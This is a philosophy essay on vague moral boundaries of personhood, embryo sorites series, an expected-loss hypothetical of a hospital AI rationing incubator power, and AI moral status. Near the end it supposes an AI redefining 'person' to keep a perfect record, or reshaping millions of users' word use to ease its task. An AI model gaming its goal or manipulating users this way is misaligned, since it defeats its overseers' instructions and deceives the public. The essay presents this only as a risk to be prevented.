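The jump also comes from assuming that moral weight is all or nothing. Suppose each stage of the embryo series has a moral weight from 0 (none) to 1 (an adult's), with the zygote at 0 and the three-year-old at 1. The changes in weight over the 999 steps between them add up to 1. If weight can take any value in between, each step could add about 0.001. If weight can only be 0 or 1, at least one step has to add the full 1.

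Dividing the series into smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. A series with a stage for every millisecond has more than a hundred billion steps. A gradual moral weight would change by a minute amount at each step, but an all-or-nothing weight would still have to go from none to full in a single millisecond.

This argument needs only the clear cases at the two ends and ordinary logic. According to Suikkanen's *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics*, Hawthorne uses the same two things to argue about moral sorites series. Hawthorne thinks the sorites can teach us something about ethics itself, and he uses epistemicism to examine some neglected questions about continuity. The question about embryos is of this kind, because it is about whether a small enough change in a being can ever greatly change how much it matters.

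Anyone who keeps classical logic and believes that moral status is all or nothing has to answer yes. Supervaluationists must also answer yes, but they don't place the jump at any particular step, so they never have to tell one of our two women that her fetus missed full rights by eight hours. Epistemicists think that some fetus does miss full rights by that margin, even if nobody can say which one.

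In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu (2014) proposes a general principle that would rule out such jumps. A pencil's qualities depend on its matter, and he thinks two pencils can't differ greatly in their qualities without differing greatly in their matter. Changing one atom can't turn a good pencil into a useless one, and he adds that a long pencil can't become short by losing a nanometre. He thinks moral properties depend on natural ones in the same way.

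Epistemicists think that a long pencil can stop being long by losing a nanometre. But a pencil just over the cutoff for "long" is hardly longer than one just under it, so the two don't differ greatly, and epistemicists can accept the principle for pencils. They can accept it for persons only if a being just over the cutoff matters hardly more than one just under it.

They might instead reject the principle. Two keys can differ by a fraction of a millimetre although only one opens the door, but the pins inside the lock explain why that fraction matters. Nothing similar explains why stage 500 should matter so much more than stage 499. On Williamson's account, our use of "person" explains why the word stands for the property that begins at stage 500 rather than the one that begins at stage 503, but not why either property should make a vast moral difference at its first stage.

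The law also contains jumps. Constantinescu mentions that people may legally watch pornography from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody thinks it is harmful one second before midnight and harmless one second after. Legislators accept this arbitrariness because people need a rule they can follow. A boundary that nobody can find is just as arbitrary, but people can't follow it.

### Moral weight that rises gradually

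In *Vague Value*, Dougherty supposes that a long enough period of pleasure would compensate someone for a broken little toe. On the epistemic view, some exact number of milliseconds is just enough. An act that breaks her toe and gives her that much pleasure is permissible, but an act that gives her one millisecond less is wrong. Since a millisecond of pleasure hardly matters, Dougherty finds it plausible that the moral difference between the two acts can't matter much either. An epistemicist should then attach less importance than we usually do to the line between permissible and impermissible acts. He quotes the philosopher Theodore Sider, who had argued that it would be unjust if a tiny difference in how much someone gave to charity decided whether she went to heaven or hell. Sider concluded that epistemicists can't keep believing that the line a vague word draws always matters as much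 as we thought.

To apply this to persons, suppose that moral weight rises evenly from nothing at stage 1 to an adult's weight at stage 500, and stays there. Each step adds about 0.2% of an adult's weight, so the fetus at stage 499 has about 99.8%. "Person" still has an exact cutoff, and perhaps nobody can know where it is, but very little moral weight depends on it.

This gets rid of the jump, but it has consequences that many people will dislike. On these figures, a fetus at stage 250, about 12 weeks after conception, has half the weight of an adult, which neither side in the usual argument about abortion believes. If the rise instead starts after stage 400 and each step adds 1%, the fetus at stage 250 has no weight. Choosing between these curves is a question for moral theory, and epistemicism doesn't help answer it.

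Gradual weight may also seem to threaten equality among people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject a view on which beings with the moral powers have more or less status according to how much they feel. They say this would create a caste system and demote a human being whose capacity for pleasure and pain was partly blunted. But weight can rise up to a certain level and then stay flat, as in our example. The curve has no jump, and everyone on the flat part is equal. Defenders of this view still have to explain why weight stops rising when capacities don't. Rawls's circle illustrates the idea but doesn't give a reason for it.

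Even if moral weight changes gradually, the decision to end a pregnancy is all or nothing. In Manley's case of the embryo and the cat, there would still be a millisecond at which it became wrong to terminate the embryo and spare the cat. But at that millisecond the two would matter almost equally, so choosing wrongly would be a very small mistake, as Dougherty's argument leads us to expect.

A simpler reply is that the cutoff for "person" doesn't matter, because what matters is what a being can feel and do, and "person" is only a convenient label. This is a good reply if "person" has Locke's psychological sense. In the moral sense, though, the cutoff is unimportant only if a being just short of it has nearly the status of a person, so this reply also requires moral weight to rise gradually. The complaint about proportion therefore affects only epistemicists who believe that moral status is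 all-or-nothing.

### The taxi and the therapist

Dougherty's other argument is about guidance. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at seven and can arrive on time only by taxi. You ought to pay a small fare but needn't pay an enormous one. If there is an exact limit, say $35.41, it is hard to see how anybody could discover it, since no amount of moral reflection would give them a reason to choose this figure over one a cent higher.

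Some philosophers think that a moral fact must, by its nature, be able to guide action. On this view, if you are obligated to take any taxi that costs less than $35.41, you must be able to choose a taxi because of that fact, and you can't do that if you can't know it. Dougherty thinks this is arguably the weakest possible connection between moral facts and motivation. He concludes that the epistemicist should deny even this connection, but he doesn't claim to have refuted her.

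Constantinescu thinks she can do so quite easily. People often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and you could believe that the limit was $35.41 and act on that. The unknowable facts are also confined to the borderline region. In our series, we can know that every stage from 520 onwards is a person, so the duty not to kill persons can guide us there.

He therefore turns from what motivates us to what justifies us. His example is Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family. Abe's patient Ben telephones in despair, and Abe goes to see him. Suppose Abe may stay for four hours, but staying a nanosecond longer would be wrong. Constantinescu's opponents believe that moral facts, by their nature, give us reasons. If they are right, this fact gives Abe a reason to leave by the end of the fourth hour, although nothing justifies him in believing that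 the limit falls there.

Constantinescu accepts that we can have reasons we don't know about, for instance because of bias. But he thinks a reason for you to act must be able to appear in a justification that you could come to know if you reasoned as well as possible. He takes the epistemicist to say that better reasoning would never reveal the boundary. It follows that moral facts near the boundary either give no reasons or give reasons that nobody could ever have.

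He then considers the reply that the limits on our knowledge of heaps and colours may come from our senses, and that a perfect reasoner could still know exactly where moral boundaries lie. He imagines a woman called Mia who wakes up with this ability and knows, among other things, when a fetus becomes a person. If Mia is possible, his principle about reasons doesn't rule out hidden moral boundaries.

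Constantinescu's answer, which has little to do with guidance, is that it would be absurd for Mia to praise Abe if he left a nanosecond before the limit but scold him if he left a nanosecond after it. He cites Matthew Kramer, who rejects unknowable obligations because they would make morality "ludicrous" and unfair. A realist can reply that thinking a moral truth unfair doesn't entitle us to reject it, so Constantinescu falls back on his principle about pencils, and his case against the epistemicist ends with the complaint about proportion. If wrongness comes in degrees, the extra nanosecond makes Abe's act only very slightly wrong, and Mia, who knows this, has almost no reason to scold him.

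### Two buttons

Sorensen defends unknowable duties in *Unknowable Obligations* (1995). In his example, you face two buttons, one that will destroy the city of Greensboro and one that will save it. If you do nothing, the city will also be destroyed. You cannot know which button is which. Sorensen says you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves Greensboro.

Sorensen opposes the principle that an act is obligatory only if the person who has to do it can know that it is. Sider (1995) defends this principle, which he calls Access, in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*. If you push the wrong button, you can say that you had no way of knowing, which seems a good excuse. But the excuse may show only that you don't deserve blame, not that you did nothing wrong. Sider is more confident of the corresponding principle about blame than of Access.

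One of Sorensen's arguments against Access is about a man who suspects that his parents' will requires him to give some of his inheritance to charity. He burns the will without reading it. Since he can no longer know about the duty, Access implies that he no longer has it. Sider accepts this and sees nothing wrong with the man keeping the money once the will is gone. In Sider's view, the wrong act was burning the will, and the man could have known that this was wrong.

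Another argument concerns vagueness directly. Suppose it is a borderline case whether you are obliged to vote. Then you can't know that you are obliged. If all obligations are knowable, as Access says, it follows that you aren't obliged, and so the case wasn't borderline. Sider replies that if it is unsettled whether you are obliged, it may be just as unsettled whether you can know it. An epistemicist can't say this, because on her view a borderline case is one in which we can't know, so she has to give up Access.

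Suikkanen reaches a similar conclusion from margins for error, using Schoenfield's example of Darryl in the park. With a margin for error, each step back down our series removes one "know", which is why the earlier argument about the zygote needed 999 of them. But if we can always know when it is wrong to kill a being for some minor reason, we can add a "know" at every step, and the argument runs from the three-year-old back to the zygote. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about the zygote has to reject either the margin for error or the claim that we can know all our duties. Suikkanen recommends rejecting the claim about duties. Perhaps moral facts in general must be able to guide action, although a few of them can't. Suikkanen also notes that Hawthorne describes indirect ways in which an unknowable moral truth can bear on what we do.

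But in the Greensboro button case, you are missing an ordinary fact about wiring, and your duty would be obvious if you knew it. At stage 500, you have all the facts about the fetus, but you don't know whether they are enough to make it a person. So someone could accept a hidden duty in Greensboro and still doubt that there is one at stage 500.

If you pushed the wrong button and then saw the wiring, you would be horrified, even if nobody blamed you. Now suppose a doctor ended a pregnancy at stage 500 and later learned that the cutoff was 500, not 501. If moral status is all or nothing, she should be horrified too, since she killed a person. If she had learned that the cutoff was 501, she should have been greatly relieved. One stage hardly seems enough to make so much difference to how she should feel. But this doubt is again about proportion, and it gives us no reason to think that a duty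 must be knowable.

### Unknowable for whom?

Williamson's version of epistemicism allows that a being with greater powers could find a boundary that we can't. This doesn't affect Dougherty's argument, which is about the person who has to act. If you are waiting for a taxi, it doesn't help that some possible being knows the limit unless that being can tell you. Rach Cosker-Rowland has suggested that ideal reasoners might detect the exact point at which it becomes wrong for Darryl to look away from his daughter. Suikkanen replies that the question is whether beings like us can always know our duties.

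Constantinescu's principle is easier to satisfy, because it concerns only what you could know if your reasoning were perfect. But on Williamson's account we would need to know as much about the use of "person" as Barney knew about the use of "rich", and perfect practical reasoning wouldn't give us that knowledge. Constantinescu can still say that no reasoner would find the reason, unless we count the study of other people's speech as part of moral reasoning, which Schoenfield found absurd. If Sorensen is right that nobody could know the cutoff, even in principle, Constantinescu's principle rules out duties that depend on it, and Sorensen has to reject the principle as well as Access.

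If "person" has a natural boundary, such as the first moment of consciousness, the case is much more like Greensboro. The doctor would then not know an ordinary fact about the fetus, just as you don't know one about the wiring.

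## An AI told to protect every person: acting when the boundary cannot be found

Suppose a hospital grows embryos in artificial incubators, as in Manley's case, and an AI runs the ward. The hospital has told the AI to protect every person. This is the AI's value target, the description of what it should promote or protect. One night the mains power fails, and the backup supply can't run everything. Embryos at stage 530 are persons and embryos at stage 470 aren't, but nobody can tell whether embryos at stages 480 to 519 are persons. The AI can't wait for philosophers to agree, so it has to decide now whether to leave each incubator on or turn it off.

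If the AI took "every" to mean that losing one person is worse than any amount of waste, it would have to protect anything with the slightest chance of being a person. It would keep every zygote on backup power while patients on the next ward went without, because some people think zygotes are persons and the AI can't be certain they are wrong. So the AI can follow the instruction sensibly only if it can compare the harm of losing a person with the harm of protecting something that isn't one.

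### Four chances in forty-one

In this example, turning off a person's incubator does 100 units of harm, and leaving on an incubator that holds a non-person does 10, because other patients need the power. The AI gives each whole number from 480 to 520 the same probability, 1/41, of being the cutoff.

Stage 482 is a person if the cutoff is 480, 481 or 482, so the probability that it is a person is 3/41, or 7.3%. Turning its incubator off has an expected loss of 100 × 3/41, or 7.3, and leaving it on has an expected loss of 10 × 38/41, or 9.3, so the AI should turn the incubator off. At stage 483 the probability rises to 4/41, or 9.8%. The expected loss is then 9.8 for turning the incubator off and 9.0 for leaving it on, so the AI should protect stage 483 and every later stage. The AI should protect an embryo when the probability that it is a person exceeds 10/110, or about 9.1%.

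Protection starts at a different stage if the stakes are different. In the following table, protecting a non-person always costs 10.

| Cost of losing a person | Probability needed | Protection starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | stage 480 |
| 100 | 9.1% | stage 483 |
| 30 | 25% | stage 490 |
| 10 | 50% | stage 500 |
| 1 | 90.9% | stage 517 |

The AI's policy therefore has a sharp threshold that the AI can state and the hospital can check, although nobody can know the cutoff for "person". If the power cut continues and other patients need the electricity more, the threshold will move to a later stage without anybody changing their mind about who is a person.

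When each mistake is assigned a loss of 10, protection starts at stage 500, which is the real cutoff in our series. The AI can't infer that this is the cutoff. If it knew that the unclear range ran exactly from 480 to 520, with the cutoff in the middle, it could calculate the cutoff. But the edges of the range are as hard to know as the cutoff itself, so 480 and 520 are only the AI's estimates.

The AI will turn off the incubator at stage 482 and keep on the one at stage 483, although the embryos are almost exactly alike. This is easier to defend than a huge difference in moral status between neighbouring stages, because the two options have nearly the same expected cost at the AI's threshold. (If moral weight rises gradually, the AI can use an embryo's weight in the calculation and needn't ask whether it is a person.)

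A more serious weakness is that the AI has no good reason to give all 41 cutoffs the same probability. It could just as sensibly think cutoffs in the middle of the range are more likely than those at the edges. Suppose the probabilities rise evenly from stage 480 to a peak at stage 500, then fall evenly to stage 520. At the original costs, protection starts at stage 488 instead of 483, 40 hours later. So the AI knows its own threshold, but the threshold depends partly on a choice the evidence doesn't settle.

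### What is worth finding out

Suppose the hospital has some money for research before the next power cut. An embryo at stage 490 has an 11/41 probability of being a person (about 27%). The AI will protect it, with an expected loss of 7.3 because the power is probably wasted. If someone like Barney could tell the AI the exact cutoff, it would never make a mistake, so his information would be worth 7.3 for this embryo. But a study is worth nothing to the AI if no possible result could change its probabilities.

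We can have evidence about something we can never know. Ancient writers report that Caesar was going bald, which makes a low number of hairs more likely, although we will never know the number. There might similarly be evidence for an early cutoff for "person". However, a survey of how people talk would help only an AI that already knew how the use of a word determines its cutoff, and such an AI could narrow the range to a few stages. Even good evidence would often not change what the AI does. If a study raised the probability of personhood at stage 490 from 27% to 40%, the AI would leave the incubator on, as it would have at 27%.

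The AI can benefit from learning facts about the embryo without knowing where personhood begins. Suppose the label has fallen off an incubator, and the embryo inside is equally likely to be at stage 470 or stage 490. The probability that it is a person is half of 27%, about 13%, so the AI will protect it, with an expected loss of 8.7. A test that revealed the stage would let the AI turn the incubator off at stage 470, with no loss, and leave it on at stage 490. The expected loss would fall to 3.7, so the test is worth 5.

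If "person" has a natural boundary, such as the first moment of consciousness, research on embryos might also reveal the cutoff. The AI can't rule out such a boundary, so it has another reason to study embryos as well as the word "person". Moral argument can also help. If the hospital's ethicists persuaded the AI to rate the loss of a person at 30 instead of 100, it would start protection at stage 490 instead of 483.

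### Is probability the right attitude?

The calculation treats the question of whether stage 490 is a person like the question of whether there is a patient behind a door. This is natural for an epistemicist, who thinks both questions have answers we don't know. Other philosophers doubt that our attitude to a borderline question is ordinary uncertainty.

Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains that Stephen Schiffer distinguishes the standard kind of partial belief, which philosophers have long studied, from a kind peculiar to vagueness. On Schiffer's view, the laws of probability govern only the standard kind. Wright accepts the observation behind the theory, that our opinion weakens along a sorites series and the contrary opinion then strengthens.

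Whether the AI treats a borderline case as uncertainty about a hidden fact could affect what it should do. Suppose that a person must have enough reason and enough feeling, and that some being is in the middle of the borderline range for both. If the AI gives each condition a probability of one half and treats them as independent, the probability that the being is a person is one quarter. But someone might be no more hesitant to call the being a person than to say that it has enough reason, and so stay at one half, just as we might be no more hesitant to call a man "tall and bald" than "tall" when he is borderline for both. If the AI should protect the being only when the probability is above one third, it would protect the being at one half but not at one quarter. An epistemicist will say that one quarter is right, because the being must meet both conditions and each is a separate unknown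 fact.

*Vagueness, Partial Belief, and Logic* (Field 2016) discusses Schiffer's further claim that it is indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters. The AI's calculation relies on classical logic because it assumes that exactly one of the 41 cutoffs is correct. Someone who gives up this assumption might have almost no confidence either that stage 490 is a person or that it isn't. Both options would then have an expected loss near zero, so the calculation would hardly favour either. Anyone who defends this attitude would need a different theory of how to act on it.

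### Copies that choose at random

Robert Williams (2014) offers one such theory in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, which considers what we should do if there is no hidden answer. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, which will disrupt him so badly that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the man who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and if he refuses he will spend the money on parties.

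Williams supposes that if Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90. If the machine simply had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha and building someone else, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But Williams thinks we have no such way to combine the two possibilities when it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega.

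Williams then imagines repeating the offer to many duplicates of Alpha, with different sums for Omega. The duplicates might always invest, always refuse, or invest only when the sum is large enough. They might also be inconstant, so that some accept and others refuse the same offer. Always refusing would treat Omega as someone else, and always investing would treat him as Alpha, so neither pattern fits a case that is supposed to lie in between. An epistemicist can explain the pattern with a threshold as ordinary uncertainty. Williams thinks any other explanation of it requires a theory on which truth comes in degrees, so he recommends inconstancy to philosophers who keep classical logic but reject epistemicism. On the theory in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, rational agents choose capriciously how to resolve the indeterminacy, and that choice limits what they may do later.

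The AI on our ward has a threshold. An inconstant AI would instead choose at random, and people would notice the difference because many hospitals could run copies of it. One copy would leave an incubator on at stage 490, and a copy in the next town would turn one off at the same stage. Each copy would then have to be consistent with its own choice, so one that protected stage 490 would have to protect stage 491 too. Parents would surely object that the program had treated two exactly similar embryos differently at random. A defender of inconstancy could reply that neither embryo was definitely a person, so the program hadn't definitely wronged either. The developers could also make the random choice once and install the result in every copy. This would be fairer, but it would be hard to distinguish from laying down a boundary.

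Williams offers his argument only for the case of survival, and thinks different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* raises objections to his theory and denies that rationality ever fundamentally requires us to be consistent over time. If that denial is right, a copy that protected stage 490 on Monday needn't do so on Tuesday just because of what it did on Monday. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys three broad approaches to moral decisions of this kind and thinks it is too early to say which will succeed.

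This gives epistemicists a practical advantage, since they can use the same method for vagueness as for any other kind of doubt. But it isn't much of a reason to believe in hidden cutoffs. A degree theorist could say that stage 490 is a person to degree 0.27 and assign a loss of 27 to turning it off, and her AI would make the same decisions as the epistemicist's.

### Drawing a line instead of looking for one

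Perhaps the AI shouldn't be estimating anything. MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* applies his idea of partly settled plans to a new worker in an apple-sorting plant. When the supervisor says "that's a large one", she is proposing to settle a little more of their shared plan for using the word "large".

On this view, the hospital has given the AI an unfinished plan. The plan rules out turning off an incubator at stage 530 but leaves stage 490 open, so the AI should ask the hospital to decide. If epistemicists are right, the hospital has instead given an exact instruction, but nobody there knows exactly what it is. MacFarlane compares people who use words with hidden boundaries to someone who points at a mess of pills and says "this one is red" but can't say which pill she means.

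An epistemicist can reply that people often give orders without knowing whom they cover. A fire officer who orders everyone off the third floor may not know who is there. MacFarlane agrees that this ignorance is harmless, because the officer has tied her order to a fact that somebody could check. Ignorance would be harmless for the hospital in the same way if it had tied "person" to a fact about embryos, such as consciousness. The hospital's ignorance is harder to defend if the cutoff depends only on how people talk.

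MacFarlane also explains that drawing a sharp line makes sense when we need to classify every case consistently, we know in advance which criteria will be most useful, and the people sorting the cases can apply them. It also shouldn't matter whether the line falls at a natural division that only experience could reveal, and there should be no limit on how many things can go in each group. A college admissions office usually doesn't meet these conditions, so it decides the clear cases first and waits to see the rest of the applications. Legislators and judges sometimes leave a line undrawn for similar reasons. The hospital needs consistency, and the AI can read the stage numbers, but nobody knows the best criterion in advance, and the backup supply limits how many embryos the AI can protect. If "person" might have a natural boundary, missing it could be disastrous. So even someone who thinks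 the line is ours to draw has reason not to fix it permanently.

If the hospital draws a line, people will disagree about whether it has kept to its original instruction. MacFarlane thinks we can make a word more precise without changing its meaning, so a hospital that announces "persons begin at stage 490" is completing its plan. Epistemicists think "person" already has a cutoff, so they see the announcement as a new instruction in the old words, like a rule that ketchup counts as a vegetable in school lunches.

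An AI can avoid this problem by setting a threshold for action without redefining "person". Our AI protects stage 483 while thinking that it is probably not a person. If electricity became much cheaper, our AI would start protecting earlier stages, whereas an AI that defined persons as beings from stage 483 onwards would have no reason to. If scientists then found that embryos become conscious at stage 450, and consciousness was what mattered, our AI would regret the incubators it had turned off. The other AI would still count no persons lost, because its definition excludes those embryos.

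Letting the AI choose the definition would be worse. It could save power and keep a perfect record by choosing stage 520. If the cutoff depends on how people use "person", an AI that talks to millions of people could make its task easier by changing that use. The hospital can prevent this by specifying that "person" has the meaning it had when the hospital gave the instruction.

### The full rights dilemma

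We may one day have to make similar decisions about AI systems. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls a system's personhood debatable if it is reasonable to think that it might be a person and also that it might fall far short. He assumes that a system with no conscious experience falls far short, and that one with the full range of human experience is a person. In January 2023, he thought that no existing system's personhood was debatable. But he expects engineers to build systems of debatable personhood before anyone has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether they are persons.

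We would then risk enslaving and killing persons if we denied these systems full rights, and sacrificing human beings for machines that feel nothing if we granted them. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire with six robots in one room and five humans in another, where we can save only one group. If the robots have full rights, we ought to save them, even though they may not be conscious. Full rights would also make it harder to switch off a dangerous system, and even testing one in a simulated world might count as deceiving it.

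Schwitzgebel says the doubt he means is "not just due to haziness around a borderline case". In his example, Robot Alpha claims to have a rich emotional life, and it either has one as rich as ours or has no experiences at all. Either way it is not a borderline case of a person, but we don't know whether it is a person. Epistemicism makes no difference here, because even someone who rejects hidden cutoffs can agree that the robot either is a person or isn't.

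But Schwitzgebel thinks real systems will be more complicated, and that we may have to ask whether a system has *enough* of whatever matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a robot feels nothing, a 10% chance that it is just like us, and a 20% chance that it has faint feelings that make it as borderline as stage 490. The probability that it is a person is 10% plus 27% of 20%, or about 15%. If research showed that the robot had faint feelings, the probability would rise to 27%, and further research on the robot wouldn't change it.

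Schwitzgebel also gives an example in which an AI has a 15% chance of being a person. It costs $10 a month to run, and you want to delete it and spend the money on a streaming subscription. He compares this to rolling a die to win some films when a 1 would kill somebody nearby. An embryo at stage 486 has a 17% chance of being a person, about the same as the chance of rolling a 1. So an epistemicist should think that turning off its incubator for the price of a subscription is as bad as rolling the die. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether the embryo is a person at stage 486 can reject the comparison, because there is a fact about which number the die lands on.

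If 60 people each roll the die, about ten of them will kill somebody, but if a hospital turns off 60 embryos at stage 486, it kills 60 persons or none, because the embryos are all on the same side of the cutoff. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but the hospital risks a much larger disaster. This applies to AI systems too, since a company might run a million copies of one. The expected-cost calculation ignores the size of the possible disaster, so anyone especially anxious to avoid catastrophes should start protecting earlier than it implies.

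Schwitzgebel considers a compromise in which a system with a 15% chance of being a person gets 15% of a person's weight. We would then save five humans over six robots, but not over 100. He objects that if the robots are persons, we are treating them as second-class citizens, and if they aren't, we may let humans die for nothing. Our AI uses a version of this compromise, so the objection applies to it. Epistemicism makes the objection stronger for borderline robots, because each one either is a person or isn't, and a weight of 15% is wrong in both cases. A degree theorist could say that a robot that is a person to degree 0.15 should get exactly this weight, but an epistemicist has to defend the compromise as the best we can do when we don't know whether a robot is a person.

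Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggest that we avoid creating AI systems if it is unclear whether they would deserve the same moral consideration as human beings. They call this the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. Epistemicists have an extra reason to like it. Better science might settle what Robot Alpha feels, but it wouldn't settle whether a borderline case is a person, so developers would have to avoid such cases even if they knew everything about consciousness.

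Developers also can't know exactly where the unclear cases start. In our embryo series, we can know that stage 479 isn't a person, but we can't know that we know it. A developer who stopped at the corresponding system couldn't be sure she had stopped in time, so she would need to stop earlier, at the equivalent of around stage 459. Schwitzgebel admits that the policy might block very valuable technology, and that companies and governments around the world would be unlikely to cooperate in enforcing it.

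### Protection in steps

*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, June 2026) proposes obligations to AI systems without asking whether they are persons. It sorts the evidence about a system into five dimensions: consciousness, good or bad feelings, awareness of its own thinking, a sense of itself as continuing through time, and agency. Each dimension has three thresholds, and stronger evidence brings heavier obligations. For the sense of self, a developer should consider continuity when updating the system at the first threshold, preserve its memory where feasible at the second, and accept strong protections against ending the system or erasing its memory at the third.

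Expected-loss reasoning supports something like these steps. Suppose failing to protect a person counts as a loss of 100. In our series, a protection should begin at stage 480 if using it needlessly is a loss of 1, at stage 483 if the loss is 10, and at stage 500 if it is 100. So less burdensome protections, such as keeping records, should start well before more burdensome ones. Mikeda also cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who think a probability of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. That threshold is right if failing to protect is 999 times as bad as protecting needlessly.

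Because the obligations depend on evidence, a developer can act on them without knowing where personhood begins. But Mikeda grades the evidence with words like "moderate", "credible" and "strong", which are also vague. This vagueness can affect which stage she assigns a system, as in her assessment of OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer and remembers earlier sessions. She finds that it meets the lowest threshold for awareness of its own thinking and for sense of self, and that its agency approaches the middle threshold without clearly crossing it. Crossing it would move OpenClaw from Stage 1 to Stage 2 on the simpler of her two scoring methods. That method also assigns Stage 2 to a system that meets the lowest threshold on three dimensions, so it is unclear why OpenClaw's agency doesn't already put it there. On her other method, strong agency without matching evidence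 of consciousness leaves a system at Stage 1.

Epistemicists think that OpenClaw's agency either has or hasn't crossed the middle threshold, and that perhaps nobody can know which. But stipulating an answer does no harm here. Mikeda says that her thresholds are provisional and that panels of experts and public deliberation should test them. A panel that decided exactly what counts as "moderate" evidence would replace the word's ordinary meaning, but people don't care about moderateness for its own sake, the way they care about persons.

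Mikeda also warns about gradual change. A developer might add persistent memory to a system, then emotional adaptation, then the ability to set its own goals, and the whole sequence might cross a threshold although no single update does. Epistemicists would reply that if the system is below the threshold at the start and not below it at the end, one of the updates took it across, for the same reason that there is a first person in the embryo series. But the developers may be unable to tell which update it was, so a rule that requires a review when an update crosses a threshold might never lead to one. Mikeda recommends keeping a profile of each system and revising it after every significant change. Small changes can add up too, so developers should also review the system at fixed intervals and compare it with the version they first assessed.
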